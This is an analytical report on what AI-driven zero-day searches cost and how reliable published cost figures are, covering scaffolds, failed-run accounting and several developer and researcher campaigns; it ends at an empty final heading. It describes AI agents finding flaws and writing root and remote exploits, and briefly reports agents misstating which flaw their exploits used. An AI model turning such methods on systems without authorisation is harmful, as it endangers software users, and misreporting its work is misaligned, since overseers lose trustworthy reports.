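# What It Costs to Find Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with AI Models, and How Reliable the Figures Are

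## What a cost figure for a zero-day counts

A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Security researchers have long looked for these flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Large language models now do some of this work by reading source code, identifying possible flaws, and running the program to test for them. AI developers, security firms and lone researchers publish what their finds cost, and the figures range from a few dollars to tens of thousands. A good part of that range comes from differences in which expenses they include and what they divide the total by, rather than from how hard the flaws were to find.

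### Zero-days, N-days and exploits

An N-day vulnerability is a flaw that someone has already disclosed or patched. Finding one again is easier than discovering a new one, because the model may have read about it in training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post from the AI developer Anthropic, says its tests used zero-days because it is hard to tell skill from memory when a flaw is already known. Even a model that has not read about a flaw gets help if its operator points it at the right component. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of the economics of software flaws, argues that this removes much of the search that a discovery price is supposed to measure.

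An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to do something, such as crash a machine or take control of it. The research organization Epoch AI treats finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it as separate capabilities, and an attacker needs both. Their costs are also separate, so a figure for finding a vulnerability does not include the cost of developing an exploit unless its publisher says so.

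### Runs, scaffolds and campaigns

A run is one attempt by a model to find a flaw in a given target, from prompt to final answer. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results.

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple scaffold. It starts an isolated container holding the program and its source code, then prompts the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code for possible flaws, runs the program to test them, and repeats. Each run ends with either a bug report or a statement that no bug exists. The scaffold gives each run a different file to focus on so that hundreds of runs don't find the same flaw. An earlier call to the model rates the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to hold something interesting, and a final call checks whether each reported bug is real and matters.

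A campaign is all the runs made against a target or set of targets, including those that found nothing. In a design like this one, the ranking and the final check also use the model, so the campaign's cost includes them even though neither finds a flaw.

### How the bill for one run adds up

Providers measure a model's use in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word. Most scaffolds reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The API list price is the provider's published price per million tokens for that access, with separate prices for input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes). Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, which several of the published searches used, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

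Input usually makes up most of the bill, even though output costs five times as much per token. A run consists of many calls, and with each one the scaffold resends the whole history, including the instructions, every file the model has opened and every test result. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on software-repair tasks and found that input dominated the cost even with caching on.

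Caching is the provider's discount for this repetition. The provider stores the part of the input that has not changed and charges less to read it again. On Opus 4.6 a cached token costs $0.50 per million, a tenth of the normal input price. The bill for a run is then:

run bill = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Take an invented run that reads 2 million input tokens over all its calls, 95% of them repeats, and writes 20,000.

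| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Cached input | 1,900,000 | $0.50 | $0.95 |
| Output | 20,000 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | 2,020,000 | | $1.95 |

Anthropic also charges slightly more for text it caches for five minutes ($6.25 per million tokens instead of $5), which brings the total to about $2.08. Without caching, the same run would cost $10.50, so estimating a bill from the token count alone can be off by a factor of five.

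The 95% cached share is realistic. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) reports that cached tokens made up 94.1% of input across six sets of coding-agent sessions. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) found a share of 99.3% in four weeks of one developer's work, where caching cut the bill by 88.6% (*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*). The size of the run is also plausible, if modest. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four agents search open-source programs for flaws from a given entry point, and average use per task ranged from about 1.0 million to 14.5 million tokens depending on the setup. The invented run would cost about $14 if it used 14.5 million tokens in the same mix.

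Anthropic halves its list price for batch processing and adds 10% for Opus 4.6 if the customer wants the computation kept in the United States. A promotion can lower what a customer pays without changing the list price, and a developer that runs its own model on its own machines spends some other amount, which outsiders do not see. The cached rate also varies as a share of the input price, from a tenth for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna ($0.02 against $0.20, according to *SecProbe* (2026)) to a fortieth for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ($0.25 against $10).

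The cost of a run does not fall in proportion to the price of a token, either. Anthropic prices Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less per token than Opus 5 and estimates that it costs 40% less to run on typical work, so half the estimated saving comes from something other than the lower token price. Attempts to save tokens can even raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns rereading the removed content.

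The provider's usage record is the best evidence of what was billed. Lu and colleagues reconciled their totals against such records. *MobileCybench* (2026), a security benchmark, uses the provider's dollar total where the log contains one and otherwise estimates the cost from token counts and a price table.

### Why failed runs belong in the bill

Most runs in a search for zero-days find nothing, and the searcher pays for them anyway. Suppose a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the other runs. The searcher pays c whatever happens and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start. So the expected cost E of a first success satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

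E = c/p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) uses this ratio as a general measure of what a correct answer from a language model costs. The ratio goes to infinity when p is zero, which is right because no budget can buy a result that the model cannot produce.

If the $2 run succeeds once in 50 tries, the expected cost of a first success is $2 ÷ (1/50) = $100. The successful run itself still cost only $2. Both figures are correct, but only the $100 is useful for planning a search. Carlini and colleagues, who publish prices for both a successful run and the whole campaign, warn that the price of the successful run "only makes sense with full hindsight".

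The $2 figure can be published without anyone lying. If fifty hobbyists each pay $2 for one run, they spend $100 in total, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them finds a zero-day. That person can truthfully report finding it for $2, while the spending of those who found nothing goes unreported.

The $100 is also only an average. Half of all searchers would succeed within 35 runs, or $70, but 36% would still have found nothing after spending $100. A searcher who wanted a 90% chance of success would need to budget for 114 runs, or $228. One campaign that ended at its first find gives a very rough estimate of p.

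Some researchers leave failed runs out of the cost on principle. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect models to tools, computes cost over completed runs only and reports the completion rate separately, because a failed run delivers no work to divide the cost by. This is reasonable when most runs succeed and the reader gets both numbers. When only one run in 50 succeeds, this method leaves out 98% of the spending, and a reader who isn't given the success rate can't work out the full cost.

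Three assumptions behind c/p are questionable. One is that failed runs cost the same as successful ones. In that same comparison, failed runs used a median of 181,806 input tokens and completed runs a median of 81,510. Bai and colleagues also found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed. If a failed run in the invented case cost $4 instead of $2, the expected cost of a success would be $198. But those results come from ordinary programming tasks. In a file-by-file search, a run on an unpromising file might stop early and cost less than a successful run, so the correction could go either way. Resolving this requires the actual spending on all runs, because multiplying the successful run's cost by the number of runs repeats the assumption.

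Another assumption is that every target is equally hard. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) examines what happens when difficulty varies. Suppose each attempt costs c, and half the tasks succeed 90% of the time while the other half succeed 10% of the time. One attempt at each task then costs an average of 2c per success. Retrying the failures once raises that average to about 2.5c, because most of them are hard tasks. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the average would stay at 2c. Huang also replayed recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 repair tasks. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The last attempt cost about $10 for each additional task completed. The average cost per find in a zero-day campaign can be just as misleading about the cost of the next one.

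The formula also assumes that the searcher can recognize a success and stop. This is nearly true for memory errors, since tools such as AddressSanitizer detect the illegal access as the program runs. But a missing permission check may not cause a crash. Pesoli and colleagues point out that such flaws depend on what the particular application is supposed to allow, so someone has to judge the model's claim, and p depends on who judges it and by what standard.

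### What the bill is divided by

A campaign produces several kinds of output, and a publisher can divide by any of them. In order of increasing strictness:

1. Candidate reports are the model's claims that a flaw exists, before anyone has confirmed them.
2. Distinct candidates are what remains after someone merges reports of the same flaw.
3. Validated findings are candidates that a test or an expert has confirmed as real security flaws.
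4. Accepted vulnerabilities are findings that the software's maintainers have confirmed as security flaws.
5. Exploitable vulnerabilities are, in the definition of Pesoli and colleagues, accepted ones with a credible path of attack under stated assumptions about the attacker. Nobody need have built the exploit.

A hypothetical campaign of 1,000 runs at $2 each costs $2,000. It yields 20 accepted vulnerabilities, the same one-in-50 success rate used above.

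| Divide $2,000 by | Count | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports | 250 | $8 |
| Distinct candidates | 125 | $16 |
| Validated findings | 40 | $50 |
| Accepted vulnerabilities | 20 | $100 |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities | 4 | $500 |

The same campaign supports both "$8 a bug" and "$500 a bug", a difference of more than 60 times, and quoting only the $2 winning run would widen the range further. The table also understates the cost in the lower rows, because it holds the bill at $2,000 throughout even though moving from one row to the next usually takes human work. Pesoli and colleagues add separate terms for that work to their cost model.

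"True positive" and "vulnerability" are easily confused. Anthropic sent 112 reports about Firefox to its maintainers. Carlini and colleagues describe all 112 as confirmed true positives, while Pesoli and colleagues count 22 accepted vulnerabilities among them. Both can be correct, since a bug can be real without being a security flaw, but the price per true positive would be about a fifth of the price per vulnerability.

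Changing the denominator can also change which model looks cheapest. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and used the same bills to rank them by cost in two ways. GPT-5.6-sol was the cheapest per successful attempt but third cheapest per task that succeeded all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth on the first measure to second on the other.

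### Four questions for every figure

Pesoli and colleagues want every campaign to publish sixteen items, including the raw candidate count, the cost of failed runs, and the hours maintainers spent on review. Four questions cover most of these items and apply to every published cost figure.

1. Which runs are in the bill? It may hold the winning run, all runs on one target, or the whole campaign. Trial runs from the weeks when someone was still tuning the scaffold rarely have an obvious place.
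2. What number divides it? "Bugs" or "findings" could mean any row of the table above.
3. Whose work is missing? Someone built the scaffold, someone sorted the reports, and a maintainer read them, perhaps unpaid.
4. Who checked? This applies to the flaws, which a model, a crash detector, a hired expert or the maintainers may have confirmed, and equally to the money, where a provider's usage record is better evidence than the publisher's own estimate.

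## Figures that AI developers publish about their own models

AI developers are well placed to measure what a search for zero-days costs, because they hold the usage records for every run, including the failures, and can test models that nobody outside the company can use yet. But they also sell those models, so they benefit when a search looks cheap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published cost figures, some for a whole campaign and some only for the attempts that succeeded.

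### Mythos Preview on OpenBSD and FFmpeg

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues spent several weeks searching for zero-days with it, using the file-by-file scaffold described earlier. The scaffold's final check discards real bugs that would affect almost nobody, which adds to the cost of the search and reduces the number of findings.

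The team made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and common in firewalls and routers, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and lets a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found it cost under $50. The campaign also produced "several dozen more findings".

The 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total, so an average run cost under $20. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. The successful run reported at $50 may have cost two and a half times the average, which raises the possibility that successful runs cost more than failed ones. Multiplying $50 by 1,000 runs would give an estimate of $50,000, more than double what Anthropic spent.

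It is less clear what counts as a finding. Carlini and colleagues had human contractors validate their highest-severity reports before sending them to maintainers, but they don't say how many of the OpenBSD findings the contractors validated. At publication, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found across all projects. The main OpenBSD flaw was one of those patched, but the other findings could be anything from distinct candidates to accepted vulnerabilities, so an accepted vulnerability could cost well above $833.

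There is some evidence that the model's reports were good. Contractors reviewed 198 of them, from across all projects, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But the team sent the contractors the most serious reports first, so the agreement may not extend to the rest.

The other campaign with a reported cost targeted FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000, or $11 to $33 each if "several hundred" means 300 to 900. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives, because a memory-error detector could confirm each crash. They describe one 16-year-old flaw in detail and say that the runs found several other important ones, three of which the maintainers had fixed by the time of the post. That works out to about $3,300 per fixed flaw, a figure that falls with each further fix.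 Although its age shows that it was hard to find, the 16-year-old flaw is not critical, and the team thinks it would be hard to exploit.

Carlini and colleagues give no cost for most of the work in the post. For example, Mythos Preview spent several hours and scanned hundreds of files to find and exploit a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gives a remote attacker full control of a server. They also ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) without getting a working remote exploit, although the model did write exploits that required an existing account on the machine. If each of those scans cost as much as an OpenBSD one, 3,000 of them would have cost up to $60,000. The post doesn't show whether the two campaigns with published costs are typical.

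### What one find in a thousand runs can support

Carlini and colleagues deserve credit for printing the campaign total of $20,000 beside the $50 figure and warning that the smaller number depends on hindsight. But the total is a weak estimate of the price of finding a flaw as serious as the main one, because it is based on a single success.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 runs had the same chance p of finding the main flaw, that exactly one did, and that each run cost $20. The best estimate of p is then 0.1%, and the formula from the previous section gives an expected cost of $20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000. But very different values of p could also have produced one success. The standard 95% interval runs from the value at which a campaign this size would have had only a 2.5% chance of finding the flaw at all to the value at which it would have had only a 2.5% chance of finding it no more than once:

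1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0025%

(1 − p)^1000 + 1000p(1 − p)^999 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.56%

Dividing $20 by each end of the range gives an expected cost of about $3,600 to $790,000. The campaign's actual cost is therefore a poor guide to how much to budget for finding a similar flaw.

Even that range is rough, because it comes from a model that treats the 1,000 runs as repeats of one experiment. Each agent actually focused on a different file, and most files do not contain the flaw. If only one run examined the right file, the average cost of finding the flaw depends on how often a run on that file succeeds. At a 50% success rate, a searcher who repeated the full sweep until it worked would spend $40,000 on average. At 10%, the average would be $200,000. Ranking the files lowers the average cost, since a searcher who starts with the most likely files and stops at the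 first serious flaw may never pay for the full sweep.

The estimate also depends on how many runs found the flaw, which Carlini and colleagues do not report. If ten did, the estimate falls by a factor of ten, to $2,000, and the interval narrows to about $1,100 to $4,200.

Selection also makes the calculation less reliable, because the team picked this flaw as the most serious after seeing all the results. A second campaign might have found a different flaw of equal severity, or none. A buyer who would accept any serious flaw has better odds than those used in the calculation, but the post gives no count of the other serious findings.

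The average cost per finding is more reliable. With 24 findings in 1,000 runs, the same method gives about $560 to $1,300 per finding. However, nobody outside the developer knows what a finding is worth.

### Two exploits for known flaws

Carlini and colleagues also priced two exploits for N-days. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to pick the ones it might be able to exploit, and it picked 40. The team then asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

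The post describes two of the successes. One cost under $1,000 "at API pricing" and took half a day. The other combined two flaws, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Neither price includes finding the flaws, which were already public.

Like the $50 figure for OpenBSD, these are the costs of successful attempts, but the correction for failed attempts is much smaller because the success rate was much higher. If every attempt on the list had cost as much as the successful one, a success rate just above one half would at most double the figures, to $2,000 and $4,000. Even doubling may overcorrect. The team chose these two examples because they best showed what the model could do, so they were probably harder and more expensive than the average success. Anthropic must have the total cost of all 40 attempts, which would settle the question.

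### Firefox: 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities

Two months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic worked with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to look for vulnerabilities in the browser using Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers began with the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages, and the model reported its first serious flaw after twenty minutes. While they checked and submitted it, the model produced another fifty distinct inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks the search covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports. Mozilla recognised 22 vulnerabilities among them and rated 14 as high severity.

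Carlini and colleagues count 112 true positives, meaning real memory errors that a detector can confirm. Mozilla judged whether an attacker could gain anything from them, and classed 22 as vulnerabilities, or about one for every five reports. The remaining 90 or so were bugs with no bearing on security, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

The share of reports that were vulnerabilities, 22 out of 112, doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because it also depends on how strictly Anthropic filtered the reports. Mozilla had asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each report, including crashes that the researchers weren't sure mattered for security. A stricter filter would have produced fewer reports and a higher share of vulnerabilities from the same runs, but it would have shifted some of the checking from Mozilla to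 Anthropic.

The rate is still useful as a stress test for the OpenBSD figures. If only one in five of the OpenBSD findings were vulnerabilities, the cost per vulnerability would rise from $417–$833 to about $2,100–$4,200. This is probably too pessimistic, because a final agent in the Mythos Preview campaign had already removed the minor bugs.

Anthropic did not publish the cost of the Firefox search, but it did publish the cost of a separate test in which it gave Opus 4.6 the reported flaws and asked it to write exploits. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, an average of $2,000 each. Because there were only two successes, the 95% interval for the expected cost per exploit is wide, from about $550 to $16,500. The exploits were crude and worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defenses, including the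 sandbox that confines a compromised page. An exploit that works on a real user's browser would also need a way past that sandbox, and the $2,000 average does not include the cost of developing one.

Anthropic concludes from this test that finding a vulnerability is "an order of magnitude cheaper" than exploiting one. Taken literally, that means each find cost about $200. For 22 vulnerabilities, the whole search would have cost about $4,400, or 73 cents a file. If Anthropic was counting all 112 bugs, the total would be $22,400, or $3.73 a file. Both totals are plausible, and they differ by a factor of five because Anthropic does not specify what counts as a find.

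The claim also applies to only one model. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the exploit test with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits instead of two. They don't report the cost, but if they made a similar number of attempts, each attempt would have to cost about 90 times as much for the cost per exploit to stay the same. Mythos Preview also found far more vulnerabilities in Firefox than the earlier 22. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the browser's own developers credit an early version of the model with 271 vulnerabilities that they fixed in a single release.

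### Smart contracts

Smart contracts are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. They suit cost studies because an exploit has a direct cash value, the amount it can take from the contract. In a study of smart contracts that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave more exact figures than Anthropic later gave for Mythos Preview.

The researchers started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain over six months. They kept those that implemented a common type of token, had traded in September, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. That left 2,849 contracts, none with a known vulnerability. In a simulated copy of the blockchain, they then ran two agents once on each contract, one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5. To succeed, an agent had to write a script that made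 a profit.

Both agents found two zero-days, worth $3,694 in simulated proceeds. The published costs are for GPT-5.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total API cost | $3,476 |
| Cost per run | $1.22 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract | $1,738 |
| Proceeds per exploit | $1,847 |
| Net profit per exploit | $109 |

The arithmetic is right, and the cost includes the 2,847 runs that found nothing. The $1,738 covers a working exploit as well as the discovery, while the cost of a find on OpenBSD covers only the discovery. However, a test based on profit leaves out any flaw that an attacker could not turn into money.

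The study's conclusion that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible is based on a total profit of $218, which a 6.3% higher API bill would have eliminated. The larger exploit was worth about $2,500 and the smaller about $1,200. The scan would have lost nearly $1,000 if the agent had missed the smaller one, and about $2,300 if it had missed the larger. Two finds are also too few to estimate the cost per find precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about $480 to $14,400.

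The proceeds are uncertain too. They depended on timing. The larger flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held the most money. An attacker would also have had competition. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the funds at risk from the larger flaw, an anonymous outsider recovered them and returned them to their owners. Someone else exploited the smaller flaw four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000. These events show that both flaws were real outside the simulation.

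Xiao and colleagues regard their cost as a rough upper bound, because most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a better filter could exclude many of those in advance. This is reasonable for the model fees, but the total leaves out the other agent and the work of building the scaffold and the filters. The researchers chose GPT-5 for the cost analysis because it was cheaper, so running both agents probably cost more than twice $3,476, for what appear to be the same two flaws.

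The $1.22 figure also needs care. The researchers describe it as the average cost for an agent to "exhaustively scan" a contract, but it covers only one attempt per contract. On their benchmark of contracts that attackers had already exploited, they gave each model eight attempts, and repeated attempts still brought some gains. A contract that passes one scan may well contain a flaw that a second would find.

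### OpenAI's Linux bill

OpenAI's largest published search targeted the Linux kernel in October 2026, using a model it had not yet released. In November it launched the public product of that work, GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports a total cost of $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,279 for each of 948 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

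Agents first selected the parts of the kernel that such a user can reach and that matter for security, about 7% of the code. Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, puts the selection at 5,034 targets and 2.8 million lines. Other agents searched this code and produced candidate reports within 12 hours. Triage agents tried to reproduce each one on a virtual machine, and others wrote exploits for the most promising. OpenAI then merged exploits that relied on the same flaw. Human researchers review each exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI reports a flaw.

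Because the counts at each stage are public, the same bill can be divided in five ways.

| Divide $1,213,430 by | Count | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports | 2,308 | $526 |
| Candidates that agents reproduced | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working exploits before merging | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws with an exploit | 948 | $1,280 |
| Previously unknown flaws with an exploit | 588 | $2,064 |

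The last count comes from Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. It means that OpenAI's $1,279 is not a price per zero-day, because more than a third of the 948 flaws were already known. Someone who wanted only zero-days would have paid about $2,064 for each one with its exploit, unless they could remove the known flaws before paying for exploits. The $526 and $704 are too high as prices for discovery alone, because the $1.2 million also covered the exploits. Calculating the price of discovery alone would require separate costs for each stage.

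OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days. By then, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. Subtracting both groups leaves 588, exactly the number OpenAI described as "previously unknown". If OpenAI counted this way, some of the 360 flaws it excluded may have been unknown on the day its agents found them, and the true cost per zero-day would be between $1,280 and $2,064.

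The claim that the exploits work seems well supported, since a script either gives its user full control or does not. But the agents were sometimes wrong about how an exploit worked. In an early run they claimed 200 successful exploits, and human reviewers found that 20 of these used a different zero-day from the one assigned. Such errors can distort the count of distinct flaws even when every exploit works. OpenAI added an independent check to catch them.

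Enter.co also reports that a July run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 exploits for $513,690. That is about $3,095 each, two and a half times the October price. In a separate test on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened kernel on which Google invites researchers to demonstrate exploits, OpenAI's system produced 21 exploits of the same kind for $32,936, or about $1,568 each. The agents also demonstrated 25 flaws that leak information, so dividing the whole bill among the 21 exploits somewhat overstates their cost. Help Net Security does not say whether the agents reused flaws from the larger run. If they did, the bill excludes the cost of finding those flaws.

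OpenAI had a commercial interest in these results. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* compares the account to guerrilla marketing for the coming model, but adds that nobody should ignore the results. A marketing motive affects which cost figure a company puts first, and $1,279 is more attractive than $2,064, but the motive doesn't make either figure wrong.

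OpenAI has a better count for Firefox, but the coverage gives no comparable cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* adds 30 known issues that the model showed to be worse than people had thought. Mozilla's engineers had already searched the code with several generations of advanced models, so these flaws were presumably harder to find than the ones Opus 4.6 found in February. Knowing what they cost to find would be especially useful for estimating the cost of searching software that others have already searched.

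### What the published bills leave out

The developers seldom publish the total spending, the number of attempts and an independently confirmed count for the same search.

| Search | Spending | Attempts | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | About 1,000 runs | Maintainers patched the main flaw |
| FFmpeg, Mythos Preview | Roughly $10,000 | Several hundred runs | Maintainers fixed three more flaws |
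| Firefox, Opus 4.6 | No bill for the search | Nearly 6,000 files | Mozilla accepted 22 |
| Smart contracts, GPT-5 | $3,476 | 2,849 runs | Outsiders acted on both flaws |
| Linux, OpenAI | $1,213,430 | 5,034 targets | Maintainers patched 61 within ten days |
| Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber | None in the coverage | None in the coverage | Mozilla rated 81 as high severity |

The smallest search has the most complete record. For both companies, the Firefox counts are the best confirmed but come with no cost figure, while the larger published costs are for searches in which outsiders had confirmed only a fraction of the flaws. This is partly because maintainers need weeks or months to fix flaws, so a company that publishes straight after a search cannot yet report which findings they accepted. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports so that they can be checked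 later, but readers cannot yet tell from these how many of the several dozen OpenBSD findings are vulnerabilities.

Carlini and colleagues also give no token counts, nor does Help Net Security's account of the Linux run. Without them, readers can't recalculate the cost for a cheaper model or new prices, or see how much of it depends on caching. Xiao and colleagues compare the tokens that different Claude models needed for successful exploits, but they estimated these counts by dividing the number of characters by four.

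The bills also exclude staff time, and the developers don't report hours or wages with any of the totals. Carlini and colleagues mention a small team, outside contractors and several days spent verifying and writing up the two N-day exploits, which together cost less than $3,000 in model fees. OpenAI's ten days included manual analysis.

The dollar figures also depend on the price used for model access. Carlini and colleagues specify API pricing for one N-day exploit and don't state the basis of their other figures, though it was probably the same. OpenAI reports its cost in API credits for a model that was not yet on sale. A developer sets the price of its own unreleased model, and customers may eventually pay something quite different. This is less of a problem for the smart-contract figure of $3,476, because Anthropic's researchers used a competitor's commercial model, and any other customer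 would probably have paid a similar amount for the same runs.

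## Reports from outside researchers and security firms

Outside researchers pay for model access like other customers, so it is clearer what their dollar figures represent. They also have less reason than an AI developer to make a particular model look cheap, although a security firm can win clients with an impressive find. Their reports are weaker on accounting. Many describe a single flaw, and the stated price may cover one lucky session or two months of work. It also leaves out the value of the researcher's prior knowledge of where to look.

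### A Linux flaw for about $116

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. CVE-2025-37899 is the flaw's number in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Heelan used no scaffold and gave the model no tools. Each run consisted of one long prompt containing source code and one answer, so the cost is easy to reconstruct because there was no growing history to resend.

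While auditing ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, Heelan had found a flaw by hand, and he wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. He first gave the model the code behind the one command that contained the flaw, about 27,000 tokens, and it found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. When he gave it the code for all the commands, about 100,000 tokens, it found the flaw in 1 of 100 runs. While reading the other answers, he came across a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about.

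The cost cited for this find is about $116. Heelan's post gives no dollar amount, but his token counts are consistent with that figure. A hundred runs of 100,000 input tokens each total 10 million tokens, which cost $100 at o3's launch price of $10 per million. The remaining $16 would buy 400,000 output tokens at $40 per million, or 4,000 per run, a reasonable length for a bug report and the reasoning behind it.

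The $116 covers the whole batch, including the runs that found nothing, and the run that found the zero-day cost a little over a dollar. How many runs found it is less certain. Heelan gives a rate of 1 in 100 for the known flaw, but for the new one he mentions only "a report". He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, which would fit two correct answers in 100 runs, one for each flaw, so probably only one run found the zero-day. If so, the 95% interval for the expected cost of finding it is about $21 to $4,600.

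The bill leaves out the same test on two Claude models and the first 100 runs, which would have added about $27 for input. It also leaves out nearly all the work that made the find likely. Heelan chose the component, wrote the model a short description of how it works and what an attacker could do to it, and told it to look for use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. He had just found one in the same file.

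His two tests give a rough idea of how much knowing where to look reduces the cost. When o3 was given only the relevant command, the input cost about $3.40 for each time it found the known flaw (27 cents a run, divided by 8%). When it was given all the commands, the input cost about $100 (one dollar a run, divided by 1%). The second rate depends on a single success, so the thirtyfold difference is approximate. Still, someone who didn't know which command to examine could have spent less by submitting them one at a time, as long as there were fewer than about 30 of similar size.

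Heelan also had much more to read in the larger test. In the first test, o3 produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones, and found no bug in the other 66 runs. (These add up to 102, so either a count is slightly off or a run produced more than one report.) That is 3.5 false reports for each correct one, compared with about 50 in the larger test, which turned up the zero-day. Heelan admits that with so many false reports, he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice a good idea. The success rate of his search therefore depended partly on how carefully he read, because a correct report only helps if someone notices it.

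### WordPress for $25

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports the lowest cost of finding a serious vulnerability. RCE, or remote code execution, lets an attacker run their own programs on someone else's server. Adam Kues, a researcher at the firm, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to do this without a password on WordPress, the software behind several hundred million websites. He let it use up to four agents at once and told it to spend at least six hours before giving up.

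The model reported a flaw that let an outsider read the site's database. Kues had doubts, so he set up a fresh WordPress site on a remote server and asked the model to retrieve the administrator's email address, which it did within minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to full control, and about four hours later the model had a working exploit. The entire process took just over ten hours.

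According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), WordPress released fixes on July 17 for two vulnerabilities, one critical and one high-severity, that together make the attack possible. The $25 therefore paid for two accepted vulnerabilities and a working exploit, while most published prices are for something much less certain.

The $25, however, is a share of a subscription fee. Kues had a $200 monthly subscription with a weekly usage limit, and the session used half of one week's allowance, or an eighth of a four-week month. A person who subscribed just for this search would have paid $200. Kues gives no token count from which to work out an API price. Subscriptions and metered access can differ a great deal in how many tokens a dollar buys. If OpenAI sells heavy subscribers their tokens at a discount, the same session would have cost more through the API.

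If usage was proportional to time, discovery cost about $15 and the exploit about $10. This split is a guess, since the number of agents running may have changed over time.

Kues gave the model little help in locating the flaw. He told it that WordPress contained a vulnerability of the right kind, though he did not know of one. He listed about ten broad areas to explore, such as file uploads and caching, that would apply to almost any web application. He took most of the remaining instructions from a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem. He used his experience mainly to rule things out. He removed the project's change history because he finds that models waste tokens searching it for hints. He also insisted on a typical installation because models sometimes assume conditions that no attacker could count on.

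The figure covers one successful session, and Kues doesn't mention any others. If that was his only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the expected cost of a similar find could be anywhere from $25 to $1,000. The range would be higher if he or his colleagues had already tried the same prompt on other software, or an older model on WordPress.

### Hacktron's two bills

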